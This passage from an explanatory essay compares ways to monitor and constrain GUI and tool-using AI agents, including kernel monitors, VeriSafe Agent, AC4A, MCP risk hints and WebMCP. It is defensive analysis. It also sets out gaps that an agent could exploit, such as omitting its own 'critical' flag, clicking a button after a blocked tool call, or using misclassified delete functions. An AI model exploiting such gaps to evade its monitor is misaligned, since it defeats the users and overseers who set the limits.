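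| Action | HTML and provenance | Network request | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the lamp in a browser | The shop's own form submits data | `PlaceOrder`, if the sitemap lists it | An encrypted connection to a server |
| Editing a shared online document | Text goes into an editable area | A WebSocket message, often in a private format | An encrypted connection to a server |
| Overwriting a photo in a desktop editor | Nothing | Nothing | The editor writes to that photo's file |

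*ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it and made agents 1.9% to 8.4% slower. It covers rules about single events and sequences of events, which made up 45% of the policies in its dataset, and leaves rules about content to other tools.

Even here, somebody has to connect the rules to what the monitor can observe. *ClawLess* (2026) notes that Linux has several system calls for similar jobs, such as `open` and `openat`, and that some calls need different permissions depending on their arguments. It uses a table to match each system call to permissions such as reading and writing. The table is also a form of documentation, but one table can serve every program on Linux, whereas every website needs its own sitemap.

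Enforcement this general misses what an action means in the application. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions, notes that a monitor in the kernel can detect a connection or a write but cannot identify either as "send email". It recommends such monitors as a backstop behind other checks. In an example from *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for programming agents, installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to a numerical address, usually with encrypted contents. AgentBouncer therefore forces all outside traffic through a proxy that can read each request's method, address and body. For a website, enforcing rules this way still requires knowing what each request does.

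When a GUI agent clicks "Save" in a spreadsheet program, the program writes the file, so a monitor that watches only the agent's process would miss the write. A monitor that also watches the spreadsheet program can reliably stop it from touching any file outside a chosen folder, which is a useful limit. But if the agent is allowed to edit the payroll file, correcting a misspelt name and deleting the salary column both end with the same program writing to the same file.

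## Will developers describe their applications for agents?

The spreadsheet program's developers know which command deletes a column, and the lamp shop's developers know which "Continue" button places the order. Several research systems and draft standards depend on developers writing this knowledge down. Some attach the descriptions to the screens people already use. Others give agents separate named functions to call, so they need fewer clicks.

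### Declaring what a tap will change

*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriSafe Agent, a checker for phone agents that requires the most detail from developers. A developer declares an app's *states*, each with a name, a description and typed variables. In a restaurant app, `RestaurantInfo` could hold the restaurant's name, and `ReserveInfo` the date, time and availability. The developer also wraps the app's click handlers. When the agent taps a button, the wrapper first reports which variables the tap would change, and the original code runs only if the new values pass the check. VeriSafe Agent therefore learns a tap's effects from code the developer wrote, whereas a judge that reads the screen has to guess them.

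In their running example, a user wants a table at restaurant R before 7 PM and tells the agent to do nothing if R isn't available then. A language model translates this request into rules that may refer only to declared states:

```
R1: RestaurantInfo(name = "R")
    and ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true)
    → Reserve

R2: Reserve and ReserveResult(success = true)
    → Done

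R3: RestaurantInfo(name = "R")
    and ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available ≠ true)
    → Done
```

Software checks each rule's syntax and types, so it would reject a rule that compares a name with the number 100. A second model then translates the rules back into English, and a third compares the translation with the original request.

Every variable starts undefined, which makes any condition on it false. When the agent searches for R, the wrapper on the search button reports the name, and the first condition of R1 becomes true. The agent picks 18:00 today, and the app shows a free table. All of R1's conditions are now true, so the agent may press the reserve button. If it had picked restaurant S, or 19:30, VeriSafe Agent would have blocked the reservation and listed the conditions that failed.

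R3 looks slightly wrong, though. It holds as soon as the agent finds one unavailable time before seven, so the task would count as finished if 18:30 was full, even if a table was free at 18:00. The user's sentence is ambiguous, and R3 encodes one reading of it without the user's confirmation.

The same language can express the $50 rule, and the monthly delivery box too:

`OrderInfo(total ≤ 50, monthly = false) → PlaceOrder`

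This works only if the shop has declared both variables.

VeriSafe Agent's most serious security weakness is that the agent being checked decides which of its actions get a strict check. Lee and colleagues changed the agent's prompt so that it flags an action as critical when the action is meant to achieve one of the objectives, such as `Reserve`. Only flagged actions are checked strictly. If an unflagged action fails a condition, the agent gets a warning, and the action goes through if the agent repeats it. That is sensible for an uncompromised agent putting three apples in a cart one at a time, but an agent under an attacker's control could leave out the flag.

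### How well it worked, and who wrote the declarations

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 popular apps. Half matched a recorded sequence of actions. In the other half, the researchers changed a detail so that the recording no longer matched, such as replacing "top-selling books" with "newly released books". VeriSafe Agent classified 94.3% correctly when it started from scratch. With a stored list of the states relevant to each instruction, it reached 98.33%, with four false alarms on the 150 matching instructions (2.7%) and one miss on the 150 altered ones (0.7%).

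These are good results for catching an agent's own mistakes, but none of the tests included an attacker, and the best figures depend on the relevant declarations already being identified.

Most of the test apps were commercial ones without available source code, so Lee and colleagues annotated the screens by hand, adding the information a developer would have declared. They argue that this has the same effect as building the declarations into the app. This is probably true for the checking software, but the test can't show whether a busy developer who doesn't know which instructions the agent will receive would declare the right things.

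It is also uncertain how much work this would take developers. Lee and colleagues estimate about 10 extra lines of code per app in their introduction, but later give 5 to 10 lines per state. The two figures agree only for an app with one or two states. The restaurant request uses three, which comes to 15 to 30 lines, and a shopping app would need many more. Lines of code are a poor measure of the work, because the developer has to choose how detailed the states should be. Lee and colleagues warn that very detailed states cause false alarms and coarse ones leave loopholes. They recommend starting with detailed states and adjusting them, which implies continuing maintenance. Some of the work may already be done, since frameworks such as Jetpack Compose and SwiftUI encourage developers to keep track of an app's state.

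In return, developers would get agents that complete more tasks in their applications. On 25 complicated tasks, the agent completed 10 without VeriSafe Agent, 19 with it, and 23 with the stored list as well. The rules also describe what remains to be done, and the agent could follow that description. Having model judges review each action didn't help the agent complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed without VeriSafe Agent.

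### One set of permissions for calls and clicks

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) bases permissions on the things an application holds. A calendar's developer might arrange its contents as a tree, with months inside years and days inside months. Each permission allows an action on part of the tree, such as reading June 2026.

For an API, the developer writes a function that works out which permissions a call needs. A second function, which I'll write as a subtraction, works out what an existing permission leaves uncovered. If a call needs *N* and the user has granted *H*₁ to *H*ₙ for the same action, AC4A computes

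R₀ = N,  Rᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁ − Hᵢ,

and allows the call only if Rₙ is empty. Suppose a call reads events from 1 January to 15 February, and the user has granted only January. The first half of February remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what is missing.

For a web page, a configuration file connects page elements to the same tree. The file for Outlook's calendar links the text "New event" to creating events, and the calendar grid to reading the displayed month. AC4A hides everything on the page that the agent has no permission for before the agent receives it. The same permissions apply whether the agent calls the API or uses the browser. If the developer has mapped both interfaces fully, the agent can't get around a missing permission by switching between them, as it could if the rules covered only one interface.

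Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission only to read June in the calendar, the agent could see June but not July, and it couldn't save an event. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstrations don't measure how often AC4A stops attacks. They call writing and maintaining the mappings AC4A's most significant practical limitation, but they don't report how long the mappings took to write.

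AC4A can't enforce the $50 rule yet. Its permissions can't compare amounts, so a $200 limit would need separate entries in the tree for "checkout" and "checkout under $200". Sharma and Grossman plan to add conditions for this.

### Tools with risk labels

The largest effort to describe functions for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its tool descriptions can include four optional hints about risk, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reviewed in a March blog post. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. For the lamp shop, a developer might fill them in like this:

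| Function | Only reads | Destructive | Safe to repeat | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `view_cart` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `post_review` | No | No | No | Yes |
| `place_order` | No | No | No | Yes |
| `delete_account` | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"Destructive" here means the opposite of additive, and the project recommends marking additive operations as non-destructive. Placing an order is additive, so a careful developer could give a $400 purchase the same labels as posting a review. The hints are useful for deciding when to ask the user, but a spending limit would have to come from the tool's parameters.

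If a developer leaves out the hints, software is supposed to assume by default that the tool makes destructive changes, can't safely be repeated, and reaches the outside world. The project acknowledges that many servers omit the hints and that client programs differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. According to the same post, no client shows the hints in its approval prompts. The closest thing in wide use is a read-only mode for GitHub's tools, which about 17% of users turn on.

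A dishonest server can label a tool as read-only and then use it to delete files. MCP therefore requires clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and the project advises network controls or sandboxing where someone needs a guarantee. Developers have proposed richer labels, including a scheme from GitHub and OpenAI for marking sensitive data. A spring working list (Model Context Protocol, 2026) still listed that scheme and a broader set of annotations as drafts, and it was unclear whether more labels were worth standardising.

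### WebMCP

MCP tools usually run on a server, separate from the application's screens. WebMCP lets a web page offer its own tools to an agent in the browser. A site can register a tool such as `checkout` in JavaScript, with a schema for its inputs, or add annotations to an HTML form. The lamp shop could turn its final form into a named tool without building a separate API.

WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome for Developers (2026), in a page updated on 7 October, calls it a proposed standard and offers it through an origin trial, which lets participating sites try an unfinished browser feature. The trial began with Chrome 149 and runs through version 156. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* report, is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), an article on a developer-tools company's blog, reports that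 Microsoft Edge had the feature behind a flag in August and that Firefox and Safari hadn't committed to it. None of these pages gives the number of sites that use WebMCP.

WebMCP currently offers a policy writer less than MCP does. Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, defines three annotations: whether a tool is read-only, whether its output may contain untrusted content, and whether an annotated form is set to submit automatically. No annotation marks a tool that makes destructive changes or spends money. A developer can have a tool request confirmation before a purchase, but how sites and agents should share responsibility for consent was still under discussion in June, according to Chrome for Developers (2026).

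A client also has to visit a site to find out whether it has tools, so someone writing a policy in advance may need to explore the site first, especially if different pages register different tools.

### Phone functions and a file for reading

Apple and Google have similar schemes for phone apps. Apple introduced App Intents in 2022. It lets developers declare actions with typed parameters for Siri, Shortcuts and other system features, and require the user to unlock the phone or confirm before an action runs. Google added AppFunctions in Android 16. Developers mark functions that the system and authorised assistants may call, and Android restricts which apps hold the permission to call them.

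Either scheme would give the lamp shop's order function a name and an amount to check, but wouldn't label the app's existing buttons. A GUI agent that taps "Continue" therefore gets no benefit from the function's declaration.

`llms.txt`, proposed in 2024, is a text file that summarises a website for language models and links to its most useful pages. It could help a policy writer find the shop's cancellation terms. Although it is sometimes grouped with these schemes, it has no format for functions, parameters or effects.

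### Will sites cooperate?

Meng and colleagues think that websites will publish the agent sitemaps that ceLLMate needs, because developers already maintain OAuth scopes and similar descriptions. A Content Security Policy (CSP), for example, lists the scripts and other material a page may load, and `robots.txt` sets out where automated crawlers may go. Site owners also want to protect their users, and safer browsing by agents might attract more users. Meng and colleagues hope a public standard would also help sites comply with AI regulation.

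Iqbal built INTACT to work without cooperation from websites, because they have been slow to adopt even established protections. The example is again CSP, whose adoption Iqbal describes as slow and incomplete, citing a 2020 study by Roth and colleagues. Iqbal also argues that nobody can write a full description of a page in advance, because third-party scripts add and change elements while the page runs.

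That second argument is strong against labels for individual page elements, such as AC4A's, but weaker against a sitemap, which lists the requests that a site's own server accepts. The site's developers control which requests it accepts, even if an advertiser's script adds elements to the page.

The precedents also differ in their incentives. A service that wants to offer other programs limited access to its accounts has to define scopes. A `robots.txt` file is short and mostly protects the site's own interests. CSP, which has the disappointing record, is the closest match to an agent sitemap, because it has to be updated as the site changes and mainly protects users from an attack they may never notice. A sitemap might do worse in one respect. A CSP that omits a necessary script breaks the page, so somebody fixes it, but ceLLMate lets unlisted requests to an approved site through, so nothing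 would alert a developer who forgot to list "Buy again".

Adoption figures partly support both sides. The count of MCP tools that Surapani and colleagues cite shows that developers will describe functions in large numbers when this makes their software usable by agents, although it doesn't show what share of applications has such tools. But WebAIM's surveys still find many unlabelled form fields, long after the web had standards for labels. Both patterns appear in MCP, where tools routinely have names and parameters but the optional risk hints are patchy.

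Developers seem most likely to describe what agents need to work and neglect what only a security policy needs. That would favour schemes in which one description serves both purposes. VeriSafe Agent's gains on complicated tasks are an argument for such a scheme, and Chrome promotes WebMCP mainly as a way to make agents more reliable.

It also matters who writes the descriptions. Meng and colleagues expect developers and their security teams to produce the sitemap. One writer in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for web marketers, expects WebMCP's security settings to fall to web and marketing staff on most teams, who are less likely to think about attacks. This is a judgement rather than a survey result, but it fits how Chrome presents WebMCP.

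Some companies may not want to describe their applications for agents. A shop that earns money from a ticked subscription box has little reason to declare `monthly` as a variable that agents should check. Zhang and colleagues noted that mobile app developers often restrict outside access for commercial reasons. Sharma and Grossman, like Meng and colleagues, assume that applications are trustworthy, so their systems offer little protection when the developer's interests differ from the user's.

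Outsiders could write the descriptions instead. Meng and colleagues point to EasyList, the shared filter list used by many ad blockers. Sharma and Grossman mapped Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but they warn that such a mapping can stop working when the page's structure changes, and volunteers would get no notice of the change.

### If most developers did it

Even widespread adoption would leave some functions undeclared, and the schemes handle them differently. AC4A requires no permission for a page element that matches nothing in the configuration file. This is practical for headings and logos, but it also leaves a "Buy again" link unprotected if the developer forgot to list it. In VeriSafe Agent, a rule can't mention the monthly box unless the developer has declared it, so the translation from English would omit that condition even if the user stated it clearly. MCP's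 cautious defaults are safer when clients follow them, but they cover only tools without hints and can't reveal a function that has no tool.

Declarations can also be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found mismatched tool descriptions on a large scale, and Sharma and Grossman's sample code contains a small example. The code decides which action a calendar call needs by searching the function's name for certain words. "Reserve", "create" and "add" count as creating, "update", "edit" and "modify" count as changing, and everything else counts as reading. If the calendar had a function called `delete_event`, an agent with permission to read June's events could also delete them. AC4A can't independently detect the error because it relies on whatever the developer's function returns.

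Developers also have to maintain the tools they expose to agents. WebMCP's early preview in February 2026 exposed these tools through `navigator.modelContext`. According to Tiwari, they have since moved to `document.modelContext`, and Chrome 150 deprecated the old name. Early adopters therefore had to revise their code within months, even if nothing else on their sites had changed. If a site isn't updated and its tools stop working, an agent can go back to clicking.

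Agents may click through a page instead of using its declared tools, even when every declaration is correct. Suppose the lamp shop offers a `checkout` tool, and a policy limits it to $50. The agent tries to buy the $400 television and the monitor blocks the call. The agent can still try the page's "Continue" button. A monitor could forbid clicking on any site that offers tools, but then the agent would lose every function that the site hasn't declared.

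If the tool and the button both cause the browser to send the same order request, a rule on that request would cover both. Whoever writes the rule has to know which request places an order. An agent sitemap includes that information, but a WebMCP tool's description doesn't.
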